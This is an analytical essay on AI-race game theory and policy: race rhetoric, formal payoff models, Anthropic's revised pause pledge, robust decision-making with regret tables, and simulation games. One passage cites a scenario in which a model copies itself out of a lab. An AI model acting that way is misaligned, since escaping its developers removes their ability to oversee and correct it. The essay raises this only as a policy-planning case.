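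Another experiment tested whether training in economics has a lasting effect. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, found that economics students defected in a prisoner's dilemma 60% of the time, compared with 39% for other students. The difference may arise because less cooperative people choose economics. In support of this explanation, John Carter and Michael Irons (1991) found that economics students already behaved differently in their first year.

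Frank and colleagues tried to get around the problem by asking students at the start and end of a term questions such as whether they would return a lost envelope of cash. Answers shifted further toward dishonesty in an economics course whose lecturer stressed game theory than in an astronomy course. But students may not act as they say they would. When Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen (1996) left stamped envelopes containing $10 in classrooms, students returned 56% of those left in economics classes and 31% of those left in other classes.

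The evidence on names is therefore better than the evidence on training. But even the experiments on names used students who played for small sums and had no past dealings or advisers, whereas officials have many other sources of information about China.

### Race talk came first

People described AI as an international race long before anyone published a formal model of one. In 1983, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's book *The Fifth Generation* urged the United States to answer a Japanese computing programme. Armstrong and colleagues' model came 30 years later. The current talk of a race with China took off in 2017, when China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, as described in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019).

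In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of race rhetoric when nobody is seriously racing from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They think the rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners and could make conflict more likely. They also say the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, so if spending rises after race talk increases, that doesn't show that the talk caused the spending.

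In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives examples of who used the story and why. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

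These examples show that companies used race talk to ask for things they wanted. They don't show that the talk changed the outcome, because governments had other reasons to fund AI and to resist regulation. Better evidence comes from a 2025 conference in Shanghai where, according to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the White House's AI Action Plan had made it much harder to argue for safety guardrails in China. The plan begins by declaring a race for global dominance. This is only one person's account, but it describes an effect on a rival, which race talk must have to be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

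It is still unclear whether China has started to behave like the rival in the race story. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for AI, does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards it. Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence, but Chinese labs invest far less than American ones. Rendall and colleagues think China may yet feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

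In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that people use talk of an AI race to justify moving fast despite great harm to others, and to justify giving up on coordination because rivals seem certain to continue. She thinks neither justification works unless racing really is in the players' interests. She compares developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

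### How far the formal models have travelled

Much of the material known to have reached powerful readers contains no formal game. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* has reportedly been influential in American policy circles. They also cite a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. They drew up the paper's prisoner's dilemma table themselves, to represent views that others had put in words. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* reports that the US vice president says he read *AI 2027*, a scenario told as a story, and that a fictional account of mass unemployment among office workers made stocks dip.

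Race talk also influences the models. According to Transformer, one idea that became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT was that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate for good. A modeller who adopts this premise gives the loser a share near zero, which produces a race in the model. An official who reads both RAND's model and Jim Mitre's Senate testimony may think that two sources independently agree, but the model only derives what follows from the premise they share.

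The clearest case of a formal idea entering policy writing is a commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. It describes the United States and China as trapped in the "suicide region", the term in Tan's model for conditions in which players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so. It concludes that deterrence cannot work and that governments must restructure the game.

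In Tan's model the region disappears if the loser's share is large enough. The commentary leaves out this condition and assumes a winner-takes-all race. It also says that the two governments already understand that the technology is unsafe. A reader who accepts this but doubts that anyone can restructure the game could reasonably decide to hurry.

That commentary is evidence of use, MacKenzie's lowest level. *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* describes a broad definition under which a scientist's assertion is performative if it has any downstream effects, and nearly every published model meets that definition. No public evidence shows that any government has changed its policy because of a race model. In the survey described earlier, American officials rated formal models among the least useful kinds of research, which suggests that any direct influence is small.

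Writers who use formal models have mostly used them to argue for restraint. Abraham and colleagues recommend verification, and Rendall and colleagues cite both their model and Armstrong and colleagues' in a paper against racing. This pattern may be due more to the writers than to the models, since people who already worry about a race are more likely to cite a model of one.

### Anthropic's lead condition

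In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

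This is close to how developers behave in a race model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a team chooses full safety only if it is far enough ahead. But a company that fears losing customers and staff could reach the same rule without any model, and Anthropic's chief executive had long argued in prose for staying ahead of China. We can't tell from the resemblance which of these explains the change, if any one does.

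The policy itself may affect the race more directly than a model could. As in Mäki's example of the promise, a company that publishes a pledge makes a commitment by doing so, and one that withdraws it tells its rivals what to expect. If two companies adopted the new rule, at most one could have the lead required for a pause, and if they were level neither would pause. Leads at the frontier have usually lasted weeks, so the condition might rarely be met. Rivals who knew this would have less reason to slow down in the hope that Anthropic would follow. Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown seven months later was consistent with the rule, since a company can refuse to stop alone and still want everyone to stop together.

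### Models of ruin as a reason to stop

A model that ends in shared catastrophe could instead encourage restraint. The best-known precedent is the nuclear winter research of 1983, in which a group including Carl Sagan calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and cool the planet. Mikhail Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Heads of state rarely give modellers such credit, but he said this long after the event and also had economic reasons to want arms control.

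The comparison makes race models seem more informative than they are, though. The nuclear winter calculations gave governments new information about the harm a war would cause, whereas a race model takes the harm as an input and can only be used to work out how players would respond to it.

Those responses differ between models. A reader of the RAND report who becomes convinced that c is very high has a reason to hold back as long as the rival does. A reader convinced by Tan's model has no such reason, because the leader and the follower fear catastrophe equally. That reader can still look for ways to change the payoffs. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) starts from Tan's suicide region and designs a voluntary scheme to close it, which would fund itself from the gains of the race and use the money to speed up safety research. The forum post *Towards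 Mutually Assured Cooperation* argues more directly from shared ruin to restraint, urging nations to acknowledge the danger early and agree on a series of achievable steps.

Fear can also make matters worse. Rendall and colleagues note that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the risk of losing control of it, but are also less likely to launch a preventive attack on a rival's programme. If a government became convinced by a model that AGI brings total dominance, it could take the risk of losing control more seriously but also become more willing to attack. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, just as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

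### Evidence of an effect

To show that a formal model changed the race, researchers would have to separate its effect from that of other talk about the race. A randomised experiment could do this on a small scale. Some participants would read nothing, some would read a prose argument about an AI race, and others would read the same argument with a payoff table for either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. All participants would then estimate the chance that a rival will race and choose a policy. The difference between the prose group and the table groups would be the effect of the formal model, and the difference between the two table groups would show whether the choice of game matters.

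Such an experiment would need about 385 participants per group, or more than 1,500 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who choose to race. The survey of national security officials got a little over 200 replies. Researchers could recruit the public instead, but they would then have to assume that officials respond in the same way.

Documents could show whether real decisions followed the same path. Examples include a policy draft that changed after a briefing on a model, or a memo that relied on a result found only in that model, such as RAND's dividing line for c. A citation in the final document would be weak evidence, since Kuklick argues that officials cite experts to support decisions they have already made. Interviews would also be weak evidence, because both modellers and officials have reasons to exaggerate the role of research. The most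 helpful evidence would be a case in which a model's results conflicted with what an official wanted and the official changed course.

### Ways of publishing

Even if a model can start a race by changing expectations, keeping it private would achieve little while companies and politicians regularly talk about a race. It would also remove the version of the argument whose assumptions readers can check. A government that discovered its rival's analysts were modelling the race in secret might draw worse conclusions than it would from a published paper.

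Changing the wording is easier. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers advise governments to be careful about calling AI a "wonder weapon" or stressing the need to race, because this could intensify nuclear competition. The naming experiments suggest that modellers should start with the title. RAND's title names only one of the two games its model can produce. Naming both would be more accurate and less likely to spread the expectation that rivals will always race. Modellers could also state the condition in the same sentence as the result, so that anyone who repeats only "both sides race" has to drop the condition on purpose.

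Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh look for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. Such descriptions help if the real game is a stag hunt. In the baseline game with a 50% risk, two developers that expect care from each other earn 45 each instead of the 25 they would get by racing. But if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that believes the hopeful description and stays careful will probably lose to a rival that goes fast. A hopeful description is safe to use only when the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, and the experts' estimates of the danger show that modellers often don't know whether they are.

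American and Chinese researchers could also publish a model together. In a stag hunt, each government needs to know that the other sees the danger and expects restraint in return. A joint paper would show both governments at once that experts on each side accept the same analysis. The signal would be weak, because researchers can't commit their governments to anything.

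## Choosing policies that hold up across many models

An official who uses race models has to choose a policy before anyone knows which model is right. Disclosure, for example, lowers the danger in some models and raises it in others, and the experts who supply the inputs disagree widely. This is deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. Analysts at RAND have worked on such decisions since the early 1990s, mostly on subjects other than AI. They run many plausible cases instead of looking for the single best forecast, and try to find a policy that does reasonably well in most of them.

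### Exploratory modelling and robust decision-making

Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, distinguished two uses of models that people often confuse. One is to build existing knowledge into a model and use it to predict what a system will do. The other, exploratory modelling, is to run computer experiments with different assumptions about a system that nobody understands well enough to predict. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) explains that no single run has to be accurate, because the analyst learns from how the conclusions change between runs. The baseline game would make a poor forecast, but it is very easy to rerun with a different loser's share.

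Lempert and Popper were then studying climate change and Eastern Europe's move to market economies, while Bankes wanted to know how imperfect models could help plan for future wars. Together, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, replaced the question of what the distant future will bring with the question of what to do today. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the resulting method, robust decision-making, in four steps:

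1. Officials and analysts list their goals, the policies they are considering and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and record how each policy performs.
3. They look for what the cases in which a policy fails have in common, a search known as scenario discovery.
4. Officials weigh the trade-offs and revise the policy, and the analysts test the new version.

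Robust decision-making starts with a policy and looks for the futures in which it would fail, rather than using a forecast to choose a policy, as ordinary policy analysis does. People who disagree about the future can therefore still agree about what the policy's success depends on.

### A water plan and an insurance law

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, made a 25-year plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. Two years later RAND helped the agency test it in 200 cases with different climates, costs of imported water and degrees of success in meeting those targets. In about 120 cases, the plan's total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, which the agency counted as a failure.

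Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, and they did harm only in combination. Rainfall had to fall by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers had to fall by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected.

RAND then tested an adaptive plan, which sets out what to do now, what to monitor and how to respond if a measurement crosses a preset threshold. The agency would take the same first steps as before, but every five years it would compare projected supply with demand and act if the gap was too large. This change cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that started with more recycling and more storage of surplus water, and that version failed in 25 cases. Adopting every available measure immediately would have prevented nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out.

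RAND's study of terrorism insurance shows how the method can expose a hidden assumption. Insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, so Congress agreed to compensate them for very large losses. When Congress debated renewing the programme in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, without the programme, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other inputs, and found that the programme saved taxpayers money over most of that range. Some race models depend just as heavily on the assumption that whoever comes second gets nothing.

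Congress renewed the programme, though it might have done so anyway, and RAND's own researchers wrote both of these accounts. The counts also depend on which cases RAND chose to run, so a plan that fails in 25 of 200 cases doesn't necessarily have a 12.5% chance of failing.

### Regret in three baseline games

Suppose a government doesn't know whether the loser of the baseline game would get nothing, half the winner's prize or 90% of it. In the earlier calculations, these shares produced, respectively, a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game in which being careful is always best.

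The government could do nothing. It could force both developers to be careful, which lowers each one's payoff by k. Or it could let each developer see how fast the other is going, which lowers each one's payoff by 1 but allows them both to choose care whenever mutual care is an equilibrium. The table gives each developer's expected payoff, assuming that the developers in the stag hunt both go fast if the government does nothing.

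| Policy | Loser gets nothing | Loser's share is 0.5 | Loser's share is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35 | 52.5 | 85.5 |
| Enforced care | 45 − k | 67.5 − k | 85.5 − k |
| Transparency | 34 | 66.5 | 84.5 |

Transparency can't end the prisoner's dilemma. When the loser's share is 0.9, the developers are careful anyway and either intervention only adds a cost.

No policy is best in all three games, but the government can compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given case than the best policy for that case. If k is 5 and the loser gets nothing, enforced care is best with a payoff of 40. Transparency's payoff is 34, so its regret is 6. An official who doesn't want to assign probabilities to the cases can choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

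| Policy | Largest regret if k = 5 | Largest regret if k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14 | 14 |
| Enforced care | 5 | 8 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |

Doing nothing has the largest regret at both costs because developers in the stag hunt would race when they could have cooperated. The largest regret from enforced care is k, which the government would waste if the developers were going to be careful anyway. For transparency it is 11 − k, which arises when the loser gets nothing. Enforced care is therefore the better choice if k is below 5.5, and transparency is better if k is above 5.5. Officials who can't agree on the loser's share could still agree to find out what enforcement would cost.

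An official who is willing to use probabilities can instead calculate how likely a winner-take-all race must be to justify enforcement. Enforced care has a higher expected payoff than transparency if the chance that the loser gets nothing is above (k − 1)/10. This threshold is 40% when k is 5 and 70% when k is 8, so an official has to believe strongly in a winner-take-all race to choose enforcement in the second case.

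The choice of policy also depends on the assumption about the stag hunt. If both developers in that game would be careful without help, doing nothing has the lowest maximum regret when k is 8. Its maximum regret is 2, compared with 3 for transparency and 8 for enforced care.

Scenario discovery can show when transparency would fail. Combining a loser's share of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 with a 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% chance that a fast developer beats a careful one gives 20 versions of the baseline game. In eight of them, both developers go fast even though each can see the other's pace. All eight have a loser's share of 0.4 or less and at least a 70% chance that a fast developer beats a careful one, and only one other version meets both conditions. As with the water plan, neither condition is enough by itself.

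### Plans with triggers

An adaptive plan can reduce the need to choose between policies. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a safety valve in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but relaxes the policy if the cuts become too expensive.

In the baseline game, a government could start with transparency and switch to enforced care if the developers kept racing even when they could see each other's pace. Suppose the race lasts for two generations of AI models and a catastrophe wipes out only one generation's payoffs. This plan's largest regret, averaged over the two generations, is then 3 when k is 5 and 1.5 when k is 8, lower in both cases than that of any fixed policy.

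But if the loser gets nothing, the government finds this out by letting the developers race for a generation, with a 30% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%. If a catastrophe ends the game for good, the adaptive plan's largest regret over both generations is 14 when k is 5, compared with 9.5 for enforcing care from the start. When k is 8, the adaptive plan still has the lower regret, at 10.4 against 15.2. A water agency that waits too long can usually correct the mistake five years later, but a government might not get a second chance with AGI.

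Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have policies with triggers, which call for stronger safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that these triggers are internal to each company and deal with one kind of hazard at a time. They leave it unclear how companies and governments would act together if, for example, a model copied itself out of a lab but couldn't improve itself any further. A company can also rewrite a trigger before anything sets it off, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

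Triggers are hard to set. False alarms damage their credibility and create pressure to relax them, while missed warnings let harm build up. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing when they didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay. The players preferred to cooperate, but each expected the others to contribute less.

Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry in which AI labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for a set of scenarios. A plan would give the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. Some participants might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. This should help most in a stag hunt.

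### Few applications to AI so far

Completed applications of exploratory modelling to AI policy are hard to find. The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, which cites work from 2026, proposes building an exploratory model because its writer had seen no computational work of this kind in AI governance. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) applied the method to defence planning in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, where they compared mixes of munitions and found one strategy that held up over a wide range of futures.

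Much of the recent work on AI recommends robust policies without testing them in this way. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulators who can act early and respond quickly when conditions change. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urge the United States to put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AGI takes. A government would still have to test specific measures against many possible courses to learn whether they avoid disaster.

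Other work tests policies against written scenarios. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, recommends trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better. It says that many proposals fail this test. A single scenario can expose a weakness that a general argument would hide, but a proposal that survives one scenario could still fail in most others.

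*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) is closer in scale to RAND's analyses. It uses generative AI for an analysis that would otherwise have been too expensive, and it lists problems with language models among its limitations. Those problems could be serious, given how differently language models behaved when researchers had them play the laboratory race.

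Race modellers often do part of an exploratory analysis by varying the inputs to their own model. Roussel and colleagues, for example, show how the outcome changes with the gap between two states. A full analysis would also vary the model's structure, for instance by testing the same treaty with and without the possibility of sabotage.

### What simulation games add

People playing a simulation game can come up with moves that a modeller hasn't thought of, and that a computer therefore can't try. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

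Four teams usually play two states and two technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and decides how to divide its research effort. The teams commit to their choices without seeing one another's, and can keep some of them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

Several patterns recurred that simple race models leave out:

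- In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing.
- Teams often stole AI technology through hacking, and a team could lose its lead in the final turn.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly, and at least one party usually broke it.
- More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, whereas RAND's model assumes that exactly one country does.
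- The Chinese government and its company usually acted as a single player, while the American companies more often deceived their government.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. In some games, players paused at an earlier stage, which often prevented a catastrophe.

An official can't infer from these patterns how likely such events are. The three facilitators whose experience the paper reports also designed the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, often with an interest in AI risk, and some who played Chinese leaders were guessing how those leaders would behave. The game also had conditions for winning, which could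 have encouraged teams to race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

The ten RAND exercises in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) included more of the people who might make such decisions, with senior government officials among the 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. RAND's Girven says that repeated exercises reveal where experts agree and where their intuitions differ. An analyst could use those disagreements to decide which assumptions to vary.

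Games are most useful for the first step of robust decision-making, when analysts list the uncertainties and policies to consider. Suppose an analyst who has read about the attacks adds a fourth case to the regret example. The loser's share is again 0.5, but transparency shows a developer's rivals which sites to attack, and the damage lowers each developer's payoff by 20. When k is 8, the largest regret from transparency rises from 3 to 13, so enforced care becomes the better choice, with a largest regret of 8. But if enforcement needs inspections that reveal the same sites, the largest regret is 13 for enforced care and 6 for transparency, so transparency is again the better choice. Without the games, an analyst might not have considered who would see the inspectors' reports.

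From the games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that whoever wins will respect the other side's independence and form of government. In a race model, such an agreement would raise the loser's share, but few of these models include one. The facilitators recognise that, like a windfall clause, the agreement would be very hard to enforce.

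### Reporting results

Modellers can adopt some of these practices without running thousands of cases. The most useful is to report where the advice reverses alongside the advice itself. For example, the summary of Abraham and colleagues' report could include the exact value of c at which the prisoner's dilemma ends.

A modeller can also name an observation that would change the advice, preferably one that somebody could make in time to act on it. In the baseline game, that observation would be developers continuing to race even though each can see that the other would slow down. For Emery-Xu and colleagues' result about disclosure, it might be evidence that developers can forecast their own progress accurately.

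Modellers should state whose losses their payoff tables include. The regret example counts only the developers' losses. If a catastrophe also causes outsiders a loss equivalent to 100 for each developer, the value of k at which transparency overtakes enforced care rises from 5.5 to 15.5. A regulator who relied on the developers' payoffs could reject a rule whose benefits to the public well outweighed its burdens. Modellers should also say which equilibrium they assume when there are several, because this choice alone can make doing nothing look like the best or the worst policy.

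An analyst who chooses the ranges alone, after seeing the results, could make almost any policy look robust. To guard against this, analysts could invite people who disagree about AI to choose the ranges together before anyone sees the results, much as the water agency's managers and constituents discussed their goals and uncertainties in workshops. Publishing the code would also let critics add their own cases and policies.

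### Who chooses the cases, and how rivals respond

Someone still has to decide what goes into the analysis. As with robustness analysis, running thousands of cases won't expose a false assumption they all share. *Human-Simulation Interaction* cites Rittel and Webber's argument that people often disagree about what a social problem is, not only about how to solve it. One official may see the AI race as a danger to everyone and another as a contest to win, so they would count different cases as failures.

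If several think tanks adapted the same model, they could all make the same mistake at the same time. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* argues that the benefits outweigh this risk and that the think tanks could coordinate to reduce it.

When policies are compared by regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. In the example with k at 5, the largest regret is 5 for enforced care and 6 for transparency. A new policy that yields 88 when the loser's share is 0.9 but only 20 in the other two games would have a largest regret of 46.5, so no official would adopt it. But adding it raises the largest regret for enforced care to 7.5 and leaves transparency's at 6, so transparency becomes the recommended policy. An interest group could exploit this by proposing extra options.

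Rival governments create a further difficulty because, unlike rainfall in water planning, they can respond to a policy. Game-theoretic models include some responses, such as developers using safer technology to go faster in the earlier example, but they can't include one that the modeller hasn't imagined. A developer that knows which measurement triggers a rule could keep just below the threshold, or do the work where inspectors don't look. Secrecy can also delay the warning until there is no time left to respond, a problem the forum post raises too.

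Keeping the triggers secret would make them harder to evade, but then they couldn't reassure anyone. Mengesha's registry would address this by making the scenarios widely available and restricting the response plans to the authority and the participants who need them. Those participants would include the developers' competitors, who need to see the plans for the registry to build trust but would also gain the most from finding a way around them.
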